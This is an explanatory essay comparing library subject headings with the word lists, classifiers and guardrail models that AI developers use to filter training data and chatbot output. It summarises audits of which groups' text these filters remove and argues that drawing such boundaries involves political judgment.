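# Who decides which contested words an AI system treats as sensitive

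## How library catalogues and AI systems use lists of words

A library catalogue describes what each book is about with terms from a controlled vocabulary, a fixed list with one approved term for each topic. Developers of AI systems also keep lists of words and topics, which they use to decide which text a system learns from, which requests it refuses and which answers it changes or holds back. Such a list may be a set of words, the categories of a classifier (a program that sorts or scores text) or a written guideline for people. All of these are sensitivity lists, which make a system remove, refuse, hedge or escalate when certain words or topics come up.

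Some of these words are contested terms, meaning that people disagree, for political or social reasons, about whether anyone should use them. Cataloguers at the Library of Congress have had to decide whether to use such terms since 1898, when they began the list that became the Library of Congress Subject Headings (LCSH).

### What a subject heading does

The Library of Congress uses soft drinks as an example to explain its subject headings. Different authors may call the same kind of drink "soda pop", "soft drink", "soda" or something else, so a reader who searches a catalogue for only one of those words could miss most of the books. Cataloguers therefore choose one approved term, the subject heading, and attach it to every book about the drink. The other words become cross-references that direct readers to the approved term, so a reader can start with any of these words and find the same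 books.

Vocabularies can prefer different terms for fizzy drinks, and nothing about the drinks determines which term should be preferred. In the National Library of Medicine's vocabulary for medical literature, the *Carbonated Beverages* (2025) entry uses that phrase as the heading and redirects "Soda Pop" and "Soft Drinks" to it. The *soft drinks* (2006) entry in the US Department of Agriculture's vocabulary instead makes "soft drinks" the preferred term, with an instruction to add "carbonated beverages" when the drink is fizzy.

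Headings also separate things that share a name. Tina Gross, a cataloguing librarian writing for the American Historical Association (2022), gives the example of Mercury, which is an element, a planet, a car and a Roman god. Headings also help people find material written in older language. A historian who searches the text of digitised papers from the First World War for "post-traumatic stress disorder" will find nothing, because nobody used the phrase then, but a heading can still lead to the papers. The headings have to change as usage does. The LCSH heading "People with disabilities" was once "Handicapped", and before that "Cripples". Gross argues that picking the word for a topic "can never be free of bias", since any choice carries somebody's point of view.

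*Library of Congress Subject Headings (LCSH)*, an encyclopedia article from the International Society for Knowledge Organization, reports that LCSH had 382,713 headings in 2022 and grows by about 4,000 a year.

### How one institution's choice spreads

Most academic and research libraries in the United States use the Library of Congress Subject Headings (LCSH), and so do many public and school libraries. A survey from 2000, cited by the International Society for Knowledge Organization (ISKO), found it in use in Australia, Britain, Canada, South Africa, Singapore and Nigeria, with translations in Turkey, Malaysia and much of Latin America. The Library of Congress's policy division decides on all the headings. It reviews thousands of proposals a year from the Library's own cataloguers and from partner libraries, and accepts most of them.

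Other libraries follow largely because they copy catalogue records, not because any law requires it. OCLC, a cooperative of libraries, runs WorldCat, a shared database of catalogue records from all over the world. When a library acquires a book, its cataloguer looks for an existing record in WorldCat and copies it, including the subject headings. If there is none, the cataloguer writes a new record, which other libraries can then copy. OCLC says that its members copy 95 percent of their records and save about ten minutes per title. OCLC has an interest in promoting its own service, but the traffic is clearly large. Its *Annual Report 2024–2025* lists 25.3 million new records in a year and 45 million exported.

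In *Exploration of Subject Representation and Support of Linked Data*, Zavalin, Zavalina and Miksa examined 100 WorldCat records that librarians had created in 2020. Ninety-nine had at least one LCSH topical heading, and each record appeared in the catalogues of between 577 and 1,514 institutions. The researchers deliberately chose widely held titles, so the record for an ordinary academic monograph would reach fewer institutions. But a heading appears on many records, so its reach is wider than that of any single record.

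Once a cataloguer links a heading in a WorldCat record to its official entry, the record updates automatically whenever the entry changes, according to OCLC's *Control headings*. Since 2012 OCLC has also run a program that makes these links without a cataloguer. It now processes around 360,000 records a day.

A library keeps its own copy of each record, however, so a change in WorldCat reaches that copy only if the library imports the new version or makes the edit itself. Connell (1996), in *Use of the LCSH System*, looked up 15 headings in 50 academic library catalogues and found that the libraries did not consistently keep up with the Library of Congress. Her study predates the linking software, and I expect libraries to keep up better now.

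Much of the copying happens because maintaining a list takes so much work. In the American Historical Association article, Gross calls keeping headings up to date a gargantuan task and says it is one reason individual libraries gave up their local lists.

### Four places where an AI system can treat a word as sensitive

A language model, the program behind a chatbot, learns from an enormous body of text and then produces its own. Its developers can use a sensitivity list on the training data, on the finished product's prompts and answers, in a separate guardrail model, and in their guidelines for human raters.

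One example can show how differently these work. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, through four training-data filters and three guardrail models. Two people then judged a sample of the sentences. The sample included one accusing the Democratic Party of letting "massive numbers of foreigners into the country" to win votes, "using the guise of asylum".

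The sentence first goes through the training-data filters. The bluntest kind is a blocklist, which matches exact words and ignores context. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes how the makers of C4, a collection of English web text from 2019, removed every document containing any word from a public list of obscene terms. *Fietje* (2024) describes the same rule for a Dutch model, with a list that includes "zak", an insult that also means "bag".

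Developers can loosen the rule. For a model small enough to run on a phone, Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (*From Data to Device*, 2026) used the German and English versions of the list behind C4, but dropped a page only when listed words made up more than 0.5 percent of it. Under this rule, a 1,000-word page can contain up to five listed words.

Blocklists can target subjects other than obscenity. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used one, written by hand, to remove text about AI systems in conflict with people. Its entries included "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator". The researchers wanted the list to catch all 230 sample documents on that theme while removing less than a tenth of the training data. Much of what it caught was technical writing about science and software.

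Other filters score the whole text instead of looking for single words. The filter in *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, rates each sample on six kinds of toxicity. In its example settings, it keeps a sample if the highest score is under 0.1 and removes it if the highest score is above 0.5. A developer can have a language model judge the samples in between.

Stranisci and colleagues tested two word lists, one of sexual terms and one of slurs, and two classifiers for toxic or abusive language. The asylum sentence passed all four filters, so a developer who used any of them would have left it in the training data, provided the rest of the page passed too.

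A developer can also check what users type and what the system is about to show them in the product itself, and a word list is enough for a simple check. Shutterstock, an image company, first used *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, which C4's makers borrowed, to keep certain words out of its autocomplete suggestions and recommendations. If the same list were used to check a chatbot's prompts, it would let the asylum sentence through, since that sentence contains none of the listed words.

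Many developers run this check with a guardrail model, a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe and names a category of harm. Meta's Llama Guard 3 has 14 categories, derived from the company's usage policy. MD-Judge, from an academic project, has 66. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a category for politically sensitive topics, which none of the four training-data filters screens for. All three models labelled the asylum sentence unsafe. A chatbot could therefore have been trained on the sentence and still refuse to discuss it when a user pastes it in and asks whether it is true.

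Whether a product refuses depends on how its developer has it respond to the label. Qwen3Guard, for example, has a third label, "controversial", for text whose safety depends on context or policy. It gave that label to a sentence about how someone examines the inside of a wart, which the other two models labelled safe. A product that shows only "safe" text would withhold this medical information, while one that also allows "controversial" text would show it.

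Human raters often do their work first. Developers give them written instructions and have them label examples, and classifiers and guardrail models then learn from such labels. When Google developed its LaMDA model, for instance, it had crowd workers help build a set of questions and answers with labels for harm (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025, *What Are They Filtering Out?*).

The raters in the 2026 audit were two linguistics students. Their guideline had three questions: whether they would remove the text, what harm keeping it could cause, and what harm removing it could cause. The asylum sentence ended up among those to keep. One student wrote that removing it would mean a "loss of some political points of view". Stranisci and colleagues chose these questions, rather than asking directly whether a text was toxic, so that the students would weigh both harms. If the students had judged only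 whether the sentence was hostile to migrants, they might well have decided differently.

### Naming and suppressing

A subject heading names a topic so that people can find material about it. Even a word that cataloguers reject usually stays in the catalogue as a cross-reference that leads readers to the right books. A word on a blocklist, by contrast, removes the whole page from the training data, and nothing tells people who later use the model that the page is missing. A guardrail model leaves the material in place but can change or block the answer a user gets.

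The line between the two is slightly blurred. Library material can be hard to find under a heading that nobody would think of, and some topics lack even a cross-reference. ISKO points out that LCSH has neither a heading nor a cross-reference for "knowledge organization", the name of ISKO's own field. Conversely, Stranisci and Hardmeier note that the developers of Meta's Llama 3 detected toxic text without removing it, and used the information at a later stage. Still, a book with a poor heading stays on the shelf, where a reader can find it by title or author.

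Library catalogues and AI systems also differ in how much outsiders can see. Anyone can download all of LCSH for free, and the Library of Congress extracted the data for the 47th edition in April 2026. Each month it also publishes a tentative list of proposed headings, and anyone may normally comment before it makes a decision. The August list (Library of Congress, 2026) gave an email address for comments and a deadline of August 24.

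AI developers seldom publish as much. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and related datasets, and grouped the methods of keeping harmful text out of training data into eight kinds, including word lists, blocked websites and in-house safety policies. They found that most developers did not release what an outsider would need to repeat the filtering. For ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, they found no mention of a filtering strategy. Those reports date from 2024 or earlier. The C4 dataset is one exception. Dodge and colleagues released a version without the blocklist, so anyone can compare the two and see what the list removed.

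Despite these differences, in both libraries and AI a few people choose words for everyone else, and others adopt their choices because reuse saves work. A library copies a record to save a cataloguer's time. Gold and colleagues put word lists and simple rules early in their filtering because these need much less computing than a trained model, and they chose a list that C4's makers had already used on web text from 2019. Most people who search a catalogue or question a chatbot never meet whoever picked the words. Librarians have been doing this longer. The first edition of LCSH was complete by 1914, and by the 1930s librarians at Howard University, Fisk University and the New York Public Library were writing their own headings because they found its terms for Black people inadequate.

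## What it means for a word to be sensitive or contested

A word can be sensitive or contested without being both. Products filter swear words that nobody campaigns about, while few developers would think to put an island's name on a blocklist, even if two countries dispute it. The label "sensitive" also covers at least five kinds of word, and each raises a different problem.

### Five kinds of sensitive word

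*The Evolving Understanding of Slurs* (Stojnić and Lepore, 2025) describes a slur as an expression that denigrates people purely because they belong to a group, such as a race, a religion or a sexual orientation. *Slurring Words* (Anderson and Lepore, 2011) distinguishes slurs from insults such as "moron", which target an individual, and from words such as "thief", which offend through what they accuse someone of. Reclaimed slurs are harder to classify. Some gay people call each other "queer" with affection or pride, while a stranger may shout the same word as abuse. The difference depends on who is speaking and to whom, which a line of text often doesn't show.

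An ordinary word for a group refers to its members without denigrating them, and they generally accept it for themselves. "Gay" is such a word, but schoolchildren have also used it to mean "bad", and it appears in a lot of hateful writing. A classifier that learns from abusive text can start to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse, and audits have found that filters flag some groups' names far more than others'. A word's status can also change. Anderson and Lepore note that African Americans once used "colored" for themselves, and that it later became offensive. People now disagree about whether "trans-exclusionary radical feminist" is a description or a slur.

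A sexual or profane word refers to sex, the body or excretion, or serves as an oath, and by convention people avoid it in polite settings no matter whom it is aimed at. "Nipple" appears in both pornography and breastfeeding advice, so a blocklist that contained it would remove both. *ShieldLM* (2024), which presents a safety detector, classes text that merely explains sexual concepts as "controversial", along with disputed policies and moral dilemmas.

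A politically disputed topic is a subject on which people hold opposing views about what governments or other institutions should do. The word for it may be inoffensive, as "vaccines" is. Vaccines are a difficult topic because they raise both political questions, such as whether a state should require vaccination for school, and factual ones, such as whether mRNA vaccines alter people's DNA (they do not). The categories in guardrail models can blur this distinction. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines the model's category "Politically Sensitive Topics" as the deliberate creation or spread of demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures. An honest opinion about school vaccination would fit the category's name but not its definition.

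A disputed name is one of two or more names for the same thing, where choosing a name means taking a side in a quarrel about the thing. Britain and Argentina both claim a group of islands in the South Atlantic, which the British call the Falkland Islands and the Argentines call the Islas Malvinas. Neither name is rude. The United Nations writes "Falkland Islands (Malvinas)", with the Argentine name in brackets. Removing or refusing the names would not help, because a system that talks about the islands has to call them something. A cataloguer choosing a subject heading has the same problem.

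### Using a word and mentioning it

"Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas" to talk about fruit, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions the word to talk about the word itself. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies this old philosophical distinction to people who quote harmful claims in order to reject them. For example, one person writes that a Covid vaccine is "an experimental gene therapy", and another repeats the phrase in a reply to say that it is inaccurate.

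A blocklist with the entry "experimental gene therapy" would catch both, because both contain that phrase. Quotation marks don't affect the match, and people writing online often leave them out anyway. Replies of this kind are also especially likely to contain listed words, because they repeat words from the posts they answer. Across 1,826 pairs of harmful posts and replies, Gligorić and colleagues found that the longest run of words a post shared with its reply averaged 3.4 words.

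A language model can take the rest of the sentence into account, but the models of the time did so unreliably. GPT-4, the best one in the study, mistook mention for use in 20 percent of the replies to hate speech and 23 percent of the replies to misinformation. When asked to detect hate speech or misinformation itself, GPT-4 wrongly flagged about 9 and 10 percent of the replies, respectively. These false flags were more than three times as common among replies in which it had also mistaken mention for use. Instructions that explained the distinction reduced the errors. Today's models are much stronger, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

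Even a perfect detector of mentions might not solve the problem for slurs, because philosophers disagree about whether quotation marks make a slur harmless. Anderson and Lepore argue that they don't, and point out that newsreaders say "the N-word" even when everybody knows they are quoting. On their view, often called prohibitionism, a slur offends because people have prohibited the word, and the prohibition covers it wherever it occurs.

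Stojnić and Lepore go further and argue that the offence attaches to a slur's sound and spelling, so it can spread to unrelated words. In one of their cases, an instructor explained that Mandarin speakers often use their word for "that", which sounds like the n-word, as a filler. The instructor then pronounced it, and the class took offence despite the explanation. In another, an Australian advertisement for Krispy Kreme replaced letters in "congratulations" with doughnuts, so that part of the word looked like a racial slur, and the company apologised. Antony (2025) replies in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs* that the offence belongs to the word, and that a sound gives offence when people recognise it as that particular word.

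If prohibitionism is right, a blocklist of slurs is less crude than it looks, because it enforces a ban on every occurrence. But the theory explains why a slur offends an audience, which is a much stronger reason to be careful with what a chatbot shows its users than to remove mentions from training data. Those mentions can help a model learn what a word means and why people object to it. Anderson and Lepore print many slurs to discuss them, so a blocklist would remove their article too.

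### Labelling a word and acting on the label

Developers who agree that a word or topic is sensitive still have to decide how the system should handle it. If they consider vaccines sensitive, for example, they have several options for a chatbot that a parent asks about vaccines. If they had removed the topic from the training data, the chatbot would know less about the evidence. If the chatbot refuses to answer, the parent will look elsewhere, perhaps somewhere worse. A balanced answer suits the question of whether schools should require vaccination, but giving equal space to both sides would mislead a parent who asks whether vaccines alter DNA. The chatbot could also pass the question to a human reviewer, who can judge the context but is slow and needs instructions.

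Qwen3Guard partly separates the label from its consequence. Its strict mode treats text labelled "controversial" as unsafe, and its loose mode treats it as safe. The Qwen team compared both modes with the labels in existing test sets, using a score out of 100 that penalises both missed harm and false alarms. For the largest version of the model, loose mode scored higher on the ToxicChat prompts (82.8 against 68.9), and strict mode scored higher on the Aegis prompts (91.4 against 76.0). The people who made the test sets had drawn the line between safe and unsafe in different places, so neither mode could match them all.

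To assign the "controversial" label, the team trained pairs of models on data with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, and applied the label wherever the two models in a pair disagreed. The label marks text near the boundary of the team's own policy and is not based on asking people what they find controversial.

People who notice the same problem can also disagree about the remedy. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, two linguistics students reviewed many sentences that advertised sex work. They wanted to remove 41 sentences for treating sex workers as commodities, but worried that removing 22 others would leave sex workers unrepresented. The adverts quoted from the two groups are fairly similar. The students also wanted to keep 54 political sentences for the viewpoints expressed and to remove 17 as slanted. Overall, they gave the same verdict on 85 percent of sentences.

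### Why every sensitivity list contains political judgments

A judgment is political, in the sense meant here, if it chooses between positions that people hold on social or political grounds, and makes that choice for others. The argument that every sensitivity list contains such judgments has three premises:

1. A list needs a boundary between what it covers and what it leaves out.
2. The boundary falls among words and topics on which people disagree.
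3. No technical measure settles the disagreement.

It follows that whoever draws the boundary takes a side. Each premise faces an objection.

Classifiers that read context need a boundary, just as word lists do. They have not entirely replaced lists, since Gold and colleagues still used one in 2026. In *Ethics Whitepaper*, Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) advise developers to think of harm in training data as a spectrum, on which they could reasonably draw the line at different levels, and to justify the level they choose. Some newer classifiers take their boundary from a written policy. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, which presents models of this kind, OpenAI states that "the developer always decides what policy to use".

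A sentence in such a policy can change what a model treats as a violation. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. One of the systems was ShieldGemma, Google's guardrail model. Its hate speech policy prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group, and a reclaimed slur can be both. When the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language was not a violation, ShieldGemma's average violation score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Its agreement with the human labels improved, but mostly because it had become more lenient overall.

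None of the eight systems agreed well with the majority view of people from the targeted communities, scoring between -0.10 and 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Many of these models are a few years old, and newer ones may well do better. But reading context perfectly would only help a model apply its policy more faithfully, and somebody would still have to write that policy.

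Adding more context can also raise political questions. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (Tedeschini and Fasulo, 2026) describes a detector of reclaimed slurs that first uses a tweet and its author's profile to estimate how likely the author is to be LGBTQ+. Somebody has to decide what counts as evidence of this, and the detector may be less likely to recognize reclaimed slurs in tweets by people who keep their sexuality private.

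People disagree about the words at the edge of a list, even though almost everyone condemns some slurs. A list of the ten worst slurs, applied only to hostile uses, would contain little that anyone disputes, but most lists extend well beyond such words. Even the worst slurs cause disagreement once a list has to cover particular uses of them. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, had 21 people label the posts that Chance and Chang later used, with each person judging a slur against a group they belonged to. Their agreement was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

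The sample was small and came from groups for people who work in AI. Some of the disagreement was probably about what an unknown writer had meant, and more context would have reduced it. But the researchers interviewed seven participants and concluded that upbringing and personal experience also played a part. So a developer who asks members of the targeted group will often get different answers.

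The remaining premise is that no technical measure settles such disagreements. Slurs might seem to be an exception. Most philosophers who write about them trace the offence to some kind of meaning, such as the idea that members of a group deserve contempt for belonging to it. If they are right, a lexicographer could in principle work out which words are slurs.

Stojnić and Lepore test whether contempt is part of a slur's meaning with "mudblood", a slur in the Harry Potter books for wizards whose parents were not wizards. A speaker can say that Hermione is a mudblood and add, without contradiction, that mudbloods are wonderful. If contempt were part of the meaning, this should sound as odd as saying that something lasted two weeks but not a fortnight. Yet the word still offends. They also observe that the *Oxford English Dictionary* gives nearly the same definition for every slur, naming the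 group and adding that the word is offensive, which records people's reaction without explaining it.

Anderson and Lepore offer an openly political alternative, arguing that a word becomes a slur when "relevant individuals" declare it one. These are usually members of the targeted group, but they admit that it is tricky to say who counts. They report that Jesse Jackson, the civil rights leader, called in 1988 for people to stop using the word "black". He failed because many African Americans had good associations with the word, from phrases such as "Black Power". A developer could not have predicted from any analysis of the word whether Jackson would succeed.

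Before developers can measure harm and draw the line where it becomes too great, they have to agree on what counts as harm. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) gives a reason to doubt that they will. Gallie imagines a championship in a game like skittles, with no points or judges, where the title goes to the team that plays best. One team bowls for speed and another for direction. Their supporters agree that they are playing the same game and give good reasons for their verdicts, but there is no general method for deciding whose verdict is right. Gallie thinks democracy is contested in the same way. Some people take it to mean mainly that a majority can remove the government, others that all citizens have an equal chance of reaching office, and others that citizens take a continuous part in politics.

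Gallie sets seven conditions for an essentially contested concept. The concept must credit a valued achievement, and that achievement must be complex, have parts that people can rank differently, and be open to unpredictable change. People who use the concept must also know that others contest their use of it. The last two conditions distinguish such a concept from mere confusion. All sides must look back to a shared model, such as the tradition of democratic revolts, and their competition must plausibly help to develop what they value.

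Few entries on a sensitivity list meet Gallie's conditions. "Nipple", "harm" and the name of an island do not credit anything as an achievement. "Safe", the label that a guardrail model gives, comes closer. A safe answer might avoid insults, give accurate medical information and leave room for unpopular opinions, and people rank these differently. It is harder to identify an original example of safety that they all look back to. Gallie's theory is also disputed. Pennanen (2021), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, finds it so obscure that it has produced conflicting interpretations, and Bowker (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, stresses that not every contested concept qualifies.

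The argument about lists needs only the more modest point that people on both sides can have good evidence and good reasons and still lack a method for deciding between them. Suppose a developer could measure exactly how much abuse a filter prevents and how much medical information it removes. People could accept both numbers and still disagree about whether the filter is worth using, especially if it benefits one group and harms another. Measurement does narrow the choice, since people with opposed politics can agree to drop a filter that removes a lot of medical text and hardly any abuse. But the developer still has to decide whose losses matter more when choosing among the remaining filters.

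## What audits show AI filters remove

Developers must know what a filter removes and whom the removed text is about before they can weigh one group's losses against another's. Researchers find this out by auditing filters, which means running them on a body of text and examining what they flag.

### What the C4 blocklist removed

In 2021, Dodge and colleagues compared C4, the collection of web text from 2019, with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8 percent of the pages but 21 percent of the text, because the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the ones that stayed. A longer page is more likely to contain a listed word, whatever its subject. Gold and colleagues' later rule reduces this problem by counting listed words as a share of the page.

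To see what the pages were about, the researchers had a program sort 100,000 of them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics.

Among words for groups of people, words for sexual orientations, such as "lesbian" and "bisexual", were the most strongly linked to removal. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22 percent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 percent of the "gay" pages to be non-offensive or non-sexual, and several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of this small sample was therefore the kind of text that C4's makers wanted to remove.

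The largest differences were between dialects. The blocklist removed 42 percent of pages in African American English and 32 percent of pages in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of pages in White-aligned English. One likely reason is that the list includes the reclaimed spelling of the n-word, which some Black speakers use without hostility. The exact percentages are uncertain because the program that identified the dialects was trained on tweets, which differ from web pages, but only a very large error could explain a gap of this size. African American English was already scarce, and the published figures imply that the blocklist cut its share of the pages from roughly 0.11 percent to 0.07 percent.

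### Comparing seven filters

Filters other than C4's blocklist could affect different people. In a 2025 study, Stranisci and Hardmeier compared seven filters: two word lists, three toxicity classifiers and two quality filters, which keep pages that resemble Wikipedia or pages popular on Reddit. They took five samples of about 103,000 web pages each and identified the people named in them. The samples averaged 128,000 mentions of people whose gender and origin the researchers could look up.

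The C4 blocklist removed 4.2 percent of the mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of those of Western men. For people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans, the figures were 3.0 percent for women and 1.6 percent for men. The slur list and the three classifiers each removed less than 1 percent of the mentions of any group. With each of the five filters, a group of women lost the largest share of mentions.

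These differences are consistent, but their overall effect on the data is small. Women accounted for about 21.5 percent of the mentions before filtering and, by my calculation from the published rates, 21.2 percent after the C4 blocklist. The quality filters had a much larger effect. The filter based on pages popular on Reddit removed 45 percent of the mentions of Western men and 33 percent of those of Western women, which raised women's share to almost 25 percent. But it was a poor safety filter because it kept 69 percent of the sentences that the other filters had flagged as harmful.

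The filters also differed in what they flagged as harmful. One toxicity classifier flagged only 36 percent of the sentences that another flagged. A developer who swaps one for the other therefore removes largely different text.

Developers have also become less open about their filters. In their survey of technical reports, Stranisci and Hardmeier describe a period around 2021 when researchers drew attention to harmful training data and some developers published their filters and datasets. Later reports were vaguer. Google's Gemma report mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content" but does not identify them. Beam's developers removed personal data and "not safe for work" content, but the safety filtering section of the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does not give the word lists, classifiers or thresholds they used.

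Outsiders can audit only public filters, which may differ from those in the leading labs. These audits are still relevant because, according to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most developers still rely on rules that exclude certain web addresses or explicit profanity.

### Which mentions filters and guardrail models flag

The 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues covered three guardrail models and four filters. The researchers started with 102,727 English web pages and tested the sentences that mentioned a gender or a regional origin.

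They measured how far any two systems agreed with a statistic called Cohen's kappa. Simple percentages can mislead here, because two systems that each flag very little will agree on most sentences by chance. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two students who judged some of the sentences agreed on 85 percent of them. But both wanted to keep most sentences, so they would have agreed on about 72 percent by chance. Their agreement exceeded chance by 13 percentage points out of a possible 28, which gives a kappa of 0.46.

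The guardrail models' agreement with the C4 blocklist, measured by kappa, was 0.25 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.50 for both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard. The guardrail models agreed only weakly with the other three filters. Llama Guard 3 agreed with the other two guardrail models only slightly more (0.30 and 0.34) than with the blocklist. Stranisci and colleagues take the agreement with the blocklist as a sign that the guardrail models react to the same words. That may be part of the explanation, but a model that understood every sentence perfectly would also partly agree with a list of sexual words, because many sentences containing them are sexual.

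The flag rates for different groups were as follows, in percent:

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist (sexual words) | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Hatebase (slurs) | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Dolma (toxicity classifier) | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| HateBERT (abuse classifier) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
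| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

The C4 blocklist and all three guardrail models flagged mentions of transgender people about 1.5 to nearly 2 times as often as mentions of cisgender people. The other three filters showed no such pattern, and the slur list flagged transgender mentions slightly less often.

The researchers report that they calculated these rates on sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so the figures do not mean that a developer who uses the C4 blocklist loses three quarters of all sentences about transgender people. The published numbers do not quite fit that description. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one filter, the four filters' rates for cisgender mentions would add up to at least 100 percent, but they add up to only 77 percent. Still, the rates are far above those for ordinary text.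 In the 2025 study, the same blocklist removed at most 4.2 percent of any group's mentions. Among the 257,210 sentences in the 2026 audit that no filter had flagged, each guardrail model labelled between 1.5 and 4.2 percent unsafe.

The comparison between groups is more informative, but it has two possible explanations. The systems may react to the word "transgender" itself, or sentences that mention transgender people may come from pornographic pages more often. The second could explain why the gap appears with a list of sexual words but not with the slur list or the toxicity classifiers. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by changing only the group's name in a sentence and running the systems again.

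The audit's most extreme rates are for Central America, which includes Mexico in the United Nations scheme. Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9 percent of mentions of the region, against 26.2 percent for other regions, and Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7 percent. Stranisci and colleagues warn that this filtering could make models worse at representing the region, but they do not explain why the rates are so high or give the number of sentences.

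The C4 blocklist flagged 99.3 percent of the Central American mentions, while the toxicity classifier flagged 8.1 percent and the slur list 0.2 percent, so nearly all the sentences must have contained a word from the list of sexual terms. They may have come from pornographic sites or sex adverts, perhaps with the same text repeated many times. The statistical test would not detect this repetition because it treats every sentence as independent. The 99.3 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that filters remove ordinary writing about Guatemala or Mexico.

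### What human readers would keep

The two students judged 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5 percent of those a filter had flagged and 91.3 percent of those a guardrail model had flagged.

This does not mean that nine out of ten flags are mistakes, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters and guardrail models disagreed. When two systems disagree, one of them must differ from the human verdict, so this sample makes the systems look worse than they are on typical text. Blatant abuse that every system recognises would be rarer in the sample than among flagged sentences in general.

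The students also agreed only moderately with each other, with a kappa of 0.46. Both were interns on the project, and Stranisci and colleagues acknowledge that two people cannot represent how judgments of harm vary between cultures. The students also weighed the harm of removing a sentence, so they could keep one they found harmful. The result is good evidence that these systems flag a lot of text that a thoughtful reader would keep, but it does not reliably measure how much.

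### A worked example of a blocklist's errors

Suppose, as an invented example, that a word occurs in 1,000 documents, of which 40 are abusive and 960 are harmless. A blocklist containing that word removes all 960 harmless documents along with the 40 abusive ones.

A classifier makes two kinds of error: it flags harmless text (a false alarm) and lets harmful text through (a miss). Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, measured both for four guardrail models on items from existing test sets, about half of them harmful. Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.8 percent of harmless items and missed 34.5 percent of harmful ones. For WildGuard, another guardrail model, the rates were 13.1 and 10.9 percent. If they made errors at the same rates on the 1,000 documents, the results would be:

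| Filter | Harmless documents removed | Abusive documents removed | Abusive documents left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 960 | 40 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 46 | 26 | 14 |
| WildGuard | 126 | 36 | 4 |

Even with Llama Guard 3, 46 of the 72 removed documents are harmless, because harmless documents outnumber abusive ones 24 to 1. The blocklist removes 14 more abusive documents than Llama Guard 3 but also 914 more harmless ones, or about 65 for each additional abusive one. Few developers would consider that a good trade. WildGuard removes eight more harmless documents than Llama Guard 3 for each additional abusive one, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is worth it.

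The classifiers would probably do worse on real documents of this kind, because all 1,000 contain a word that makes them look suspicious, while Hu's items were mostly short prompts and statements on many subjects. Hu also did not measure error rates separately for different groups. This matters because models can wrongly flag harmless text about a particular group. Two general-purpose language models, for example, flagged a harmless sentence about coming out to one's parents. Guardrail models can also miss text that demeans a group politely. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) reports that they detect hateful and toxic text well but often miss stereotypes.

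Developers can also combine keyword lists with classifiers. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes filters meant to remove text about biological weapons and related biology. In the last stage of training, a keyword list alone removed 9.36 percent of documents. Using the list to choose documents for a classifier to check removed only 4.96 percent.

An audit can show developers which groups lose text and how much, but not which removals are justified. Suppose 40 of 1,000 documents about one group are abusive, and 10 of 1,000 about another. A perfect filter would remove four times as many documents about the first group, so its flag rates would look biased. Auditors can detect over-flagging only by comparing how often a filter flags harmless text about each group, which requires somebody to decide which text is harmless.

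That decision can be as hard as it was for the sex-work adverts. In the 2025 study, pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that such removals are not necessarily bad, but point out that the removals make particular groups even less visible.

### What filtering achieves

The best evidence for filtering concerns dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the targeted biology but did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also resisted further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text meant to restore that knowledge, more than ten times as much as models with other safeguards could withstand.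 This resistance matters most for models that anyone can download and retrain. Filtering does not help if a user supplies the missing information in the prompt, because the model can still use it.

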